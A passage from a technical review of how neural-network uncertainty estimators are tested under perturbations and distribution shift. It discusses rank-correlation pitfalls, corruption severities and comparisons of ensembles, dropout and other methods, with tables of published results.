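Averaging first also loses a main advantage of rank correlations, that they depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a rescaling changed C's last two scores from 1.30 and 1.60 to 0.91 and 0.92. The order of all fifteen scores would stay the same, and so would the three correlations within inputs. But the averages would now fall after the third strength, and their correlation with strength would drop from 1.0 to 0.6. Xu-Darme and colleagues chose Spearman's coefficient to compare methods with different ranges of values. With averaged scores, this works if the scales differ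 only by a constant factor or offset, but not if one stretches some parts of the range more than others.

### Detection, curves and actual errors

A simpler test uses one perturbation strength and measures how well the uncertainty score separates perturbed images from clean ones. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, did this with Gaussian blur at the highest of five severities. Predictive entropy from an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.93 on ImageNet and 0.92 on CIFAR-10.

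The result provides little evidence about milder blur. Xu-Darme and colleagues chose not to use this kind of test because weak perturbations leave the two sets of scores almost identical. An AUROC near 0.5 at low strength could therefore come from a poor estimator or from damage too slight to matter.

Researchers also plot a measure against severity instead of reducing the results to one number. Average entropy should rise with severity, and the curve shows by how much. Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, should stay low and flat. Computing it requires the correct labels, which are the same for the damaged images as for the clean ones.

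Krishnan and Tickoo compared three versions of a single network on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training. They trained another with an extra loss that penalises both confident wrong answers and uncertain right ones. For the third, they took an ordinary network and divided its raw outputs by a constant, which they chose on separate validation images using the same loss. The table gives the calibration error in percent, averaged over 16 types of corruption, with severity 0 for clean images:

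| Network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.6 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| Trained with the extra loss | 3.4 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 23.2 |
| Rescaled after training | 2.1 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 27.7 |

The error grows at every step in all three rows, so its rank correlation with severity is 1.0 for each network. The correlation doesn't show that the networks differ by more than eight percentage points at severity 5, or that their order changes. The rescaled network is best up to severity 2, and the one with the extra loss is best from severity 3. A test at only one severity would also have missed this change.

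Perturbations can also produce errors of different sizes, with the error itself as the risk indicator. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, trained networks to estimate the distance to each part of a photographed room. At test time they added Gaussian noise to each photograph, with a random amplitude between 0 and 0.5. They then correlated the networks' uncertainty with the actual error, and Spearman's coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.54 across four methods. This design doesn't assume that noise raises risk, but it requires the true distances. It also compares different photographs, so differences in their difficulty again affect the result.

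### Confidence that rises with damage

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested 14 detection methods on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although two methods timed out on ImageNet. They used the following perturbations:

| Perturbation | What changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation, with a filter 3 pixels wide | 0 to 10 |
| Gaussian noise | Share of noise | 0 to 1 |
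| Brightness | Share of the original image in a blend with black | 0.1 to 1 |
| Rotation | Angle | 0° to 180°, and 180° to 360° |

Their methods produce confidence scores, which should fall as blur or noise increases, so a good correlation is negative for these two. (For brightness it is positive, because a value of 1 means the undamaged image.) On ImageNet, some methods responded to blur and noise in opposite directions:

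| Method | Correlation with noise | Correlation with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.71 | −1.00 |
| Mahalanobis detector | −1.00 | 0.98 |
| ViM | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CODE | −0.85 | −0.93 |

The average maximum softmax probability fell steadily as the images got blurrier, but it mostly rose as they got noisier. The Mahalanobis detector responded correctly to noise but not to blur. A test that used only blur would make the maximum softmax probability look perfect and the Mahalanobis detector nearly as bad as possible, and a test that used only noise would swap their positions. A result for one perturbation therefore doesn't show how a method handles perturbations in general.

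Some failures follow directly from how a method works, and in those cases the test reveals a real defect. One of the 14 methods records the range of each neuron's activity during training and counts how many neurons fall outside their range on a new image. Blurring or darkening an image reduces the activity, so fewer neurons fall outside their range and the method's confidence rises. Xu-Darme and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why another method's confidence rose with noise on both CIFAR sets.

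When they averaged the correlations, counting those with the expected sign as positive, the averages ranged from 0.20 for the Mahalanobis detector to 0.75 for CODE. CODE, their own method, looks for visual patterns typical of the predicted class. They introduced the benchmark and its top-scoring method in the same paper, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The reversals are more convincing evidence because they were large and affected well-known methods.

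### Ladders of severity

Researchers often use a fixed series of perturbation strengths so that their results are comparable. For handwritten digits, they commonly rotate the digit by increasing angles or shift it sideways by increasing numbers of pixels. For photographs, the best-known series is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It contains ImageNet images altered by corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Krishnan and Tickoo used 16 corruption types at these five severities, which gives 80 corrupted versions of a test set.

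A severity from 1 to 5 is a position on a list of settings, not a physical measurement like an angle or a number of pixels. For noise, it determines how much random variation to add to each pixel, and for blur, how widely to spread each pixel over its neighbours. The designers chose the settings separately for each corruption, and the settings have no common unit, so severity 3 blur and severity 3 noise needn't be equally harmful.

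One could match the corruptions by their effect, for example by choosing settings that lower a reference network's accuracy by the same amount. But a network that relies on fine texture would lose more accuracy from blur than one that relies on outlines, so settings that match for one network may not match for another.

These differences are a problem when an experimenter computes a single correlation across several corruptions. If blur at severity 1 does more harm than noise at severity 3, a correct estimator gives the blurred image the higher score and is penalized for it. Xu-Darme and colleagues avoid this by computing a correlation for each corruption and then averaging them.

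The same setting can also have different effects on different datasets. A filter 3 pixels wide covers about 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, but only about 1% of the width of the 224-pixel-wide images that ImageNet classifiers typically receive.

### Ties and saturation

If an estimator gives every copy of an input the same score, the rank correlation is undefined, because its formula divides by the spread of the ranks, which is zero. The experimenter then has to choose how to treat these inputs, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the scores are constant for 90% of the inputs and rise steadily with perturbation strength for the other 10%. The average correlation is 1.0 if the constant inputs are left out and 0.1 if they count as 0. AUROC needs no special rule here, because it counts each tie as half.

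A constant score satisfies the "not lower" property, but neither convention reflects this. Counting a constant score as 0 treats it like one that changes at random, and leaving it out favors an estimator whose score stays constant on most inputs.

Partial ties are also common, especially for scores with few possible values, such as the number of members of a five-network ensemble that disagree with the majority. A score that stays level for the first four strengths and rises at the fifth has a Spearman coefficient of 0.71. So does a score that rises after the first strength and then stays level, although the two estimators would behave very differently in use.

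A score that jumps early and then levels off may be correct. Once a perturbation has made an object unrecognisable, strengthening it can't make the prediction much riskier. The score may also have reached its maximum, which for predictive entropy with ten classes is 2.30 nats. Scores on a plateau usually fluctuate a little, and these fluctuations determine their ranks. If the lowest of five strengths gets the lowest score and the order of the other four is random, Spearman's coefficient can range from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5.

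The blur that Xu-Darme and colleagues used levels off in this way. Their filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of a square of nine pixels. As the standard deviation grows, the nine weights become equal, so the weight of the original pixel approaches 1/9, or 0.111:

| Standard deviation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the original pixel | 1.000 | 0.204 | 0.131 | 0.114 | 0.112 |

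Nearly all the blurring happens below a standard deviation of 2, but four fifths of the range lies above that. If the strengths are evenly spaced, most of the ranked images differ little in blur. This may be why seven of the 14 methods have the same correlation of −0.88 with blur on CIFAR-10. The images would keep getting blurrier if the filter widened along with the standard deviation.

### Perturbations that turn back

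Some perturbations make an image less typical and then typical again as their strength increases. A handwritten 8 rotated by 180° is an 8 again, so a good estimator's score should rise and then fall. If the scores are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°, their correlation with the angle is 0. Shifts can have the same problem. MNIST digits are 28 pixels wide, so if pixels shifted off one side reappear on the other, a shift of 28 pixels restores the original image.

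Rotating a 6 causes a different problem, because at 180° it looks like a 9. A classifier that confidently predicts "9" is wrong under the original label, even though its prediction is reasonable for the rotated image. The rotation has made the label invalid, so this is no longer a covariate shift.

Xu-Darme and colleagues expected confidence to fall steadily as images were rotated from 0° to 180° and then to recover, so they tested the two halves of the circle separately. But every method's average confidence had several peaks. They came every 45° for CIFAR-10 and every 90° for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and MNIST had one at 180°. From 0° to 180°, the strongest correlation between rotation angle and confidence for any method was −0.55 on CIFAR-10 and −0.32 on CIFAR-100.

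They suggest that the networks may be partly insensitive to certain rotations. The images may also play a part, because a 90° rotation moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's place, whereas a 45° rotation leaves blank corners and requires interpolation. This could explain the peaks at 90°, but not those at 45° on CIFAR-10. Either way, the weak correlations are a reason to doubt that the angle measures damage before blaming all 14 methods. For digits, using only rotations up to 90° would avoid the return to a familiar shape.

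### Corruptions in the training data

Many networks train on altered copies of their training images, a practice called data augmentation. A network trained on many slightly blurred photos of dogs may classify them as accurately as sharp ones. Its uncertainty score should then stay flat under mild blur, but the test would still rate this network below one that trained only on sharp images and is less reliable on blurred ones.

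A fair comparison between estimators requires training them all with the same augmentation, and preferably testing them on a corruption that none of them has seen. Training on a few corruptions doesn't remove the need for such tests because, as Krishnan and Tickoo note, it is hard to cover every kind of input a network might receive in use.

Choi and colleagues show how much augmentation can matter, although their results come from OOD detection. Their method predicts a direction and a length for each output, and its uncertainty score depends on how far the direction vector's length is from 1. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.82 on near-OOD sets and 0.86 on far-OOD sets. Adding blends of two images, with labels blended to match, to the training data raised these figures to 0.88 and 0.90. The same blending didn't consistently help other methods and made some of them worse.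 An experimenter who compared one method trained with augmentation to another trained without it could easily mistake the effect of training for the quality of the estimator.

### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

A perturbation can raise the risk of error by removing information from the input, which increases aleatoric uncertainty. It can also make the input unlike anything in the training data, which increases epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty score is expected to rise in both cases, but for different reasons.

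When each stronger copy is a further damaged version of the weaker one, information theory guarantees that the average aleatoric uncertainty never falls. Gaussian noise is an example, since adding more noise to a noisy image gives a noisier one. If $X_s$ is the copy at strength $s$ and $Y$ is the true label, then

$$H(Y\mid X_{s+1})\ \ge\ H(Y\mid X_s)$$

where $H(Y\mid X_s)$ is the entropy of the true label probabilities for a given copy, averaged over all copies. This is the Bayes risk under log loss at that strength.

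The guarantee applies to the average, not to each input. Suppose two clean images are equally common, and the probability of "cat" is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Heavy blur makes them indistinguishable, so the probability becomes 0.7 for both. The average entropy rises from 0.51 to 0.61 nats, but the first image's entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.61, because the blurred picture could just as well have come from the clearer image. If an estimator reported these entropies exactly, its correlation with blur strength would be −1 on the first image and 1 on the second. Averaging these correlations gives 0, while averaging the entropies across images before correlating gives 1. Cases like this should be uncommon in datasets where almost every clean image is clear, since the entropy of clear images can hardly fall.

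A rotation by 90° removes no information, because turning the image back restores every pixel. If uncertainty rises, it must be because the network hasn't learned to handle rotated images, and training on them could reduce it. Darkening is mostly similar, but reducing an image with 256 brightness levels to a tenth of its brightness leaves only about 26 levels, so some detail is lost. Adding noise to a photograph hides detail and also makes the image unlike the training data. Predictive entropy combines the two kinds of uncertainty, so a rise in it could come from either or both.

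Artificial data can separate uncertain outcomes from unfamiliar inputs. Choi and colleagues trained a network on the curve $y=x^3$ for $x$ between −4 and 4. To make outcomes uncertain for familiar inputs, they added random noise to the outcomes only between −2 and 2, with a standard deviation that grew from 0 to 20. They tested unfamiliar inputs by asking for predictions outside the training range. The estimated uncertainty followed the true standard deviation closely in the noisy interval and also grew outside the training range. Because they had set the noise on the outcomes themselves, they could compare the estimate with the true value in the same units. The width of a blur can't be used this way, since it doesn't determine how uncertain the blurred image's label should be.

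## How do ensembles, Bayesian networks and single networks respond to these tests?

Several of the eight papers behind Ielanskyi and colleagues' three properties introduced methods that researchers still compare. Welling and Teh (2011) add noise to a model's training updates so that the successive weights are approximate samples from the distribution a Bayesian network needs. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) use dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They leave it on after training, run the same input several times and average the predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) introduced deep ensembles. Other methods need only one network and one run per input. Malinin and Gales (2018) model the probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors, and Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) compare an input's internal features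 with those of the training data.

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose its tests too, so broad comparisons are better evidence of how methods differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had tested ensembles on OOD inputs, but Ovadia, Nado and colleagues knew of no large comparison of methods on shifted data, so they ran one in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). The comparison isn't fully independent, because Lakshminarayanan was on the team, but they published their code and the models' predictions so others can check the results.

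### The first large comparison

The comparison covered seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network:

| Method | How it makes a prediction | Runs per input | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | One run with fixed weights | 1 | 1 network |
| Temperature scaling | Divides the ordinary network's raw outputs by a constant | 1 | 1 network |
| Deep ensemble | Averages 10 separately trained networks | 10 | 10 networks |
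| Dropout | Averages runs with random units switched off | 128 on images | 1 network |
| Variational inference | Learns a mean and a spread for each weight, then averages over random draws | 128 on images | 2 networks |
| Last-layer dropout | Uses dropout only before the last layer | 1, plus repeats of the last layer | 1 network |
| Last-layer variational inference | Learns a spread only for the last layer's weights | 1, plus repeats of the last layer | Slightly over 1 network |

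The 128 runs apply to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while MNIST used 300. Temperature scaling uses clean validation data to choose its constant, as Krishnan and Tickoo did for their rescaled network. Variational inference and dropout only approximate the distribution over weights, so exact Bayesian inference would not necessarily fail where they do.

Ovadia and colleagues used several kinds of data:

| Training data | Increasing shift | Inputs from other classes or sources |
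|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Rotation, or sideways shifts that wrap around | notMNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | SVHN house numbers |
| ImageNet | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | None |
| Posts from 10 newsgroups | None | 10 other newsgroups, and sentences from a large text collection |
| Online advertisements (Criteo) | Random replacement of categories | None |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

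For the advertisements, the network predicts whether a user will click. Each example has 26 categorical features, and the experimenters changed each feature to a random new value with a fixed probability, which is the perturbation strength.

For the shifted data, they plotted accuracy and two measures of the predicted probabilities against shift strength. For inputs with no correct label, they plotted the distributions of entropy and confidence. They didn't reduce the results to an AUROC or a rank correlation.

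One of the two measures is calibration error. The other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If a network assigns 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", its Brier score is 0.02 when the picture shows a cat and 1.62 when it shows a dog. (The formula in the paper also divides by the number of classes, but the ImageNet scores, some of which are above 0.9, are possible only without that division.)

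The Brier score complements calibration error because it penalizes a classifier whose probabilities don't distinguish one input from another. Such a classifier is useless, but it can still be perfectly calibrated if it gives every input the overall class frequencies, because its probabilities then match the observed frequencies.

### Calibration on clean data

Both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates generally fell as the shifts grew stronger, regardless of method. The next table gives the calibration error, in percent, over the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A quarter of the corrupted versions have an error below the lower quartile, and a quarter have an error above the upper quartile.

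| Method | CIFAR-10 lower quartile | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet lower quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
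| Variational inference | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 5.8 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower calibration error than the ensemble at the lower quartile, where the corruptions harm calibration least. At the upper quartile, its error is 18.0%, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble. Temperature scaling uses a constant that corrects for the network's overconfidence on clean images, and this constant stays the same when the network becomes more overconfident on corrupted ones.

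This failure recurs across data types. On rotated and shifted digits, every method except the ordinary network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. On the advertisements, temperature scaling raised the ordinary network's median calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3%.

Temperature scaling looked better on SVHN, where it produced the highest entropy of all the methods, but high entropy on house numbers doesn't establish that a method separates them from familiar images. A constant that makes a network less confident also raises the entropy of its predictions on familiar images. With two classes, dividing the raw outputs by a positive constant never changes the order of the entropies, so the AUROC for OOD detection would stay the same. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the order can change, and so can the AUROC.

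### Where ensembles do better

The ensemble had the best median Brier score on all three datasets for which Ovadia and colleagues published these figures:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.733 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.726 | 0.391 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.754 | 0.373 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | – | 0.512 |
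| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.723 | 0.379 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.766 | 0.396 |

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its better results could come from size alone. To test this, the experimenters doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. This makes size an unlikely explanation, although a network with twice the filters is still smaller than ten networks. Results improved as ensembles grew to as many as 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain.

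The result also held for text and DNA. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on posts from the ten other newsgroups than on posts from the familiar ones. It was also the best method in the test with unfamiliar bacteria, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

On the advertising data, the ensemble's lead was small, and dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random. The scores were also poor. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so a model that always predicted a 25% chance of a click would score about 0.38. At the median level of shift, the ordinary network did no better than that, and the ensemble did only slightly better.

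An ensemble can help only if its members disagree where they are likely to be wrong, which they don't always do. Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to outline organs and tumours in medical scans. They tested them on scans with added noise, rotations or blank rectangles, and on MRI scans after training on CT scans. The 20 members of their ensemble lacked diversity, and the ensemble's uncertainty was unreliable across the shifts.

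These tests favour methods that reach several distinct solutions, such as a descendant of Welling and Teh's approach that repeatedly raises the learning rate during training, so the weights leave one good solution and settle into another. The evidence is limited because the test sets of clean scans were small, with only 10 to 59 scans each. In addition, one criterion was that uncertainty should be high on shifted scans, and a method that gives every scan a high score would meet it.

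### Dropout and variational inference

The results for approximate Bayesian methods depend much more on the data. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under strong rotations and shifts. It was generally less confident than the other methods, and its confident answers were right more often. Most of the other methods made confident predictions on notMNIST characters, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier had three years earlier.

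This success didn't carry over to larger problems. Variational inference came third on CIFAR-10 by median Brier score, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet and on the text network. On the advertisements, its Brier score was 0.512 at all three quartiles, with a calibration error of 25%. A model that always predicted "no click" with certainty would get about 0.5 and 25%, so training had probably produced something close to that. Such a model's entropy stays near zero no matter how many categories are randomized.

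They conclude that the ranking on MNIST doesn't predict the ranking elsewhere. This is a reason to discount evaluations that use only handwritten digits, which are popular because they take little compute.

Dropout's results are mixed even within one dataset. Ovadia and colleagues write that it consistently beat temperature scaling on the image sets, but their figures only partly support this. On ImageNet, dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better, with a median calibration error of 4.3% compared with 7.2% for temperature scaling. However, its Brier score, which measures the overall quality of the predicted probabilities, was worse than that of temperature scaling and even of the ordinary network.

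Restricting the randomness to the last layer takes much less computation, because most of the network runs only once. But the earlier layers then process an unfamiliar input the same way every time, so the repeated predictions can't reflect uncertainty about those layers. On CIFAR-10, neither last-layer method had a lower median calibration error than the ordinary network. On text, both gave more confident wrong answers than the ordinary network, especially on sentences from the outside collection. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout slightly beat the ordinary network on both measures.

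More recent tests on tabular data also found that dropout responds weakly. Choi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs of six small regression datasets, on subjects such as concrete strength and wine quality. They compared four methods after rescaling each one's confidence to stay at or above 0.9 on clean validation data. On the noisy data, confidence hardly changed on any dataset for dropout or for evidential learning, in which a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. The ensemble's confidence fell clearly on three datasets, and their own method's fell on all six.

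These flat curves don't mean that dropout's scores were useless. Within the noisy data, its uncertainty often ranked the errors well, as Spearman's coefficient between uncertainty and error shows:

| Dataset | Dropout | Evidential learning | Ensemble | Choi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.77 | 0.63 | −0.09 | 0.83 |
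| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Power plant | 0.65 | −0.07 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Wine quality | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

Dropout did better than the ensemble on four of the six datasets. An estimator can therefore do badly at detecting that a whole dataset has become noisier, yet still help choose which noisy cases to send to a human.

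The rescaling may also have affected the curves. The least confident validation input limits how far each method's scores can be stretched, so one extreme validation score could flatten a method's response everywhere else.

The different responses are also a poor basis for ranking the estimators, because the four methods made different predictions. Noise badly degraded the predictions of Choi and colleagues' own method, whose typical error on the power plant data was 387, compared with 49 for evidential learning, 120 for the ensemble and 214 for dropout. The method's uncertainty score is proportional to the size of the predicted output, so very large predictions tend to produce large scores. A drop in confidence was right for that model, but smaller errors warrant a smaller drop.

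How much dropout's predictions vary also depends on the dropout rate, which is the share of units switched off. A higher rate produces more variation but can make the predictions worse. Javanbakhat and colleagues chose rates that didn't significantly reduce performance, 0.2 for one set of scans and 0.05 for the other two. A weak response from dropout may therefore partly reflect a low rate, and the method might respond differently at another rate.

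### What one network can do

A single network's probabilities aren't the only source of an uncertainty score. In their OOD tests with CIFAR-10 classifiers, Choi and colleagues included two methods that use the network's internal features instead: the Mahalanobis detector and the distance to the nearest training examples. The table gives the AUROC for three of the six OOD sets and the average over all six:

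| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Textures | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Dropout, 50 runs | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Nearest training examples | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The ensemble beat the ordinary network's top probability on each set, but only by 0.02 to 0.04. Nearest-neighbour distance used one network instead of five and did slightly better than the ensemble on average, though the ensemble was slightly better on CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set.

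The advantage of ensembles over single networks thus depends on the score used for the single network. Ovadia and colleagues compared only methods that output class probabilities, because some OOD detectors need OOD examples or an extra "none of the above" class, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Feature distances also have weaknesses. For example, the Mahalanobis detector responds wrongly to blur on ImageNet. Feature distances also don't provide the class probabilities needed to compute measures such as the Brier score.

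### How much the uncertainty rises

Two estimators can both give higher scores to shifted inputs but differ greatly in how much higher. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, studied this with object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. They trained three detectors on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and tested them on COCO-O, which contains similar objects in six other settings. Precision here is mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1. With dropout, the results were:

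| Test images | Faster R-CNN precision | Faster R-CNN entropy | YOLOv8x precision | YOLOv8x entropy | RT-DETRx precision | RT-DETRx entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.270 | 0.796 | 0.499 | 0.0092 | 0.449 | 0.094 |
| Bad weather | 0.168 | 1.101 | 0.413 | 0.0101 | 0.393 | 0.094 |
| Paintings | 0.148 | 1.289 | 0.382 | 0.0103 | 0.414 | 0.100 |
| Handmade objects | 0.102 | 1.505 | 0.261 | 0.0102 | 0.284 | 0.114 |
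| Cartoons | 0.090 | 1.374 | 0.211 | 0.0104 | 0.226 | 0.110 |
| Sketches | 0.059 | 1.310 | 0.201 | 0.0103 | 0.201 | 0.105 |
| Tattoos | 0.064 | 1.569 | 0.156 | 0.0112 | 0.137 | 0.125 |

Each detector's precision fell by about 70% or more from COCO to the tattoos. Faster R-CNN's entropy rose by 97%, YOLOv8x's by 22% and RT-DETRx's by 33%. Müller and colleagues conclude that Faster R-CNN represents uncertainty better and that the other two appear overconfident.

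Ranking the detectors by rank correlation instead of size of response reverses their order. Across the seven sets of images, Spearman's coefficient between entropy and loss of precision is 0.75 for Faster R-CNN, 0.82 for RT-DETRx and 0.93 for YOLOv8x, which has the smallest but most consistent response.

The sizes of the responses aren't directly comparable either. Faster R-CNN spreads a total probability of 1 over the classes, and its entropy can exceed 6 bits for the 80 classes of COCO. The other two detectors give each class a separate probability, so Müller and colleagues computed an entropy for each class and averaged over the classes. If a detector gives 79 of the classes a probability of 0, this average can't exceed 1/80, or 0.0125 bits. YOLOv8x's values, between 0.0092 and 0.0112, are close to that limit, so its small rise may come partly from the averaging.

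The detectors also discard boxes below a confidence threshold before the entropy calculation. This can remove the most uncertain detections and hide part of the rise. Müller and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to this threshold and call for tests that don't depend on it.

A model can also have a large rise and still be poorly calibrated. On ordinary COCO images, Faster R-CNN with dropout had a calibration error of 21%, compared with 6% for YOLOv8x and 9% for RT-DETRx.

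The rise in entropy depended more on the detector than on the form of randomness. Müller and colleagues compared dropout with a variant that switches off blocks of neighbouring units and with their own method, which skips whole groups of layers. Across the three methods, entropy rose between COCO and the tattoos by 73% to 113% for Faster R-CNN and by 15% to 22% for YOLOv8x. They didn't test deep ensembles, so we can't tell from their results whether an ensemble of the same detectors would respond more strongly.

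In regression, a predicted variance has the same units as the squared error, so the two can be compared directly. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein et al., 2026) provides the figures for such a comparison. BatchEnsemble reduces the number of parameters in an ensemble by having its members share most of their weights. A layer with $p$ inputs and $q$ outputs has $pq$ shared weights, and each extra member adds $p+q$ scaling factors, plus $q$ optional offsets. For one of the paper's datasets, ten ordinary networks have 46,100 parameters and a ten-member BatchEnsemble has 7,584.

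To create a shift, they chose the two most influential numerical features of each dataset. They removed every example with a value in the top or bottom 2.5% of either feature from the training data, then added those examples to the test set, where they made up about half. For house prices in California, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the average variances were as follows. The last column squares the published typical errors, which are rounded, so it is approximate:

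| Method | Epistemic variance, ordinary test | Epistemic variance, shifted test | Total variance, shifted test | Squared error, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.03 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.03 |
| Dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.29 |
| Single network | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

The deep ensemble's epistemic variance rose the most. If the predicted variances were right, the average total variance would roughly match the average squared error. By this measure, the ensemble's variance was about 13 times too large and the single network's about 7 times too small. Dropout came closest, although its predictions were much worse than the ensemble's.

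A few extreme inputs can dominate such averages, so they don't establish which method is best. In the same test, the deep ensemble had the best log loss, while the single network had the best calibration, which Blørstad and colleagues measured by how often the true price fell within the predicted intervals.

Blørstad and colleagues conclude that BatchEnsemble matches deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data. This may not hold for images. They cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues, which found that BatchEnsemble was clearly worse than deep ensembles at image classification, in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that sharing weights in image networks keeps the ensemble members too similar, but they note that this doesn't explain why Zamyatin and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler network on MNIST.

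On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, the same kind of shift had almost no effect. The deep ensemble's total variance went from 0.026 to 0.027, BatchEnsemble's fell from 0.029 to 0.026, and the single network's stayed at 0.025. The typical prediction error hardly changed either, so the estimates had little extra error to reflect.

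## Is an unfamiliar or perturbed input more likely to be answered wrongly?

Rewarding an estimator for raising its uncertainty on corrupted images or inputs from another source makes sense only if those inputs are riskier. Ielanskyi and colleagues describe three risk indicators, of which only incorrectness records an actual error. The other two record conditions under which errors are usually more common.

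Ovadia and colleagues wanted predictions to become more uncertain as the test images shifted further, "assuming shift degrades accuracy". Shift did degrade accuracy in their experiments, but the definitions of out-of-distribution labels and perturbation strength don't guarantee this, because an experimenter can choose a blur level or a second source of images without knowing how it affects the error rate.

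### New classes and new conditions

Under semantic shift, the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are more likely to be answered wrongly holds by construction. If the OOD set contains no objects from the classifier's classes, every prediction on it is wrong, so any classifier with those classes has a risk of 1 under zero-one loss.

Under covariate shift, the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes, and the classifier may predict it. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on their picture of an ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. Some shifts could even make a wrong answer less likely. A second hospital may have a better scanner than the one that supplied the training data, and brightening an underexposed photograph may make the object easier to recognise.

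Averly and Chao (2023) point out in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that labelling every covariate-shifted image as OOD amounts to assuming that the classifier gets all ordinary images right and all shifted images wrong. Labelling all the shifted images as in-distribution, as in the full-spectrum test, amounts to assuming that it gets those right too.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics can detect covariate shift almost perfectly. These statistics can show that an image looks different, but they contain little information about whether a particular classifier will get it wrong, so a method can predict the OOD label well without predicting errors well.

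### How much error rates rise

Models often make more errors on average when inputs are unfamiliar or perturbed, but the size of the increase varies widely. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors. A standard network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The error rate rose at every step, as the test requires, but the network still classified about four in five images correctly at a factor of 2.

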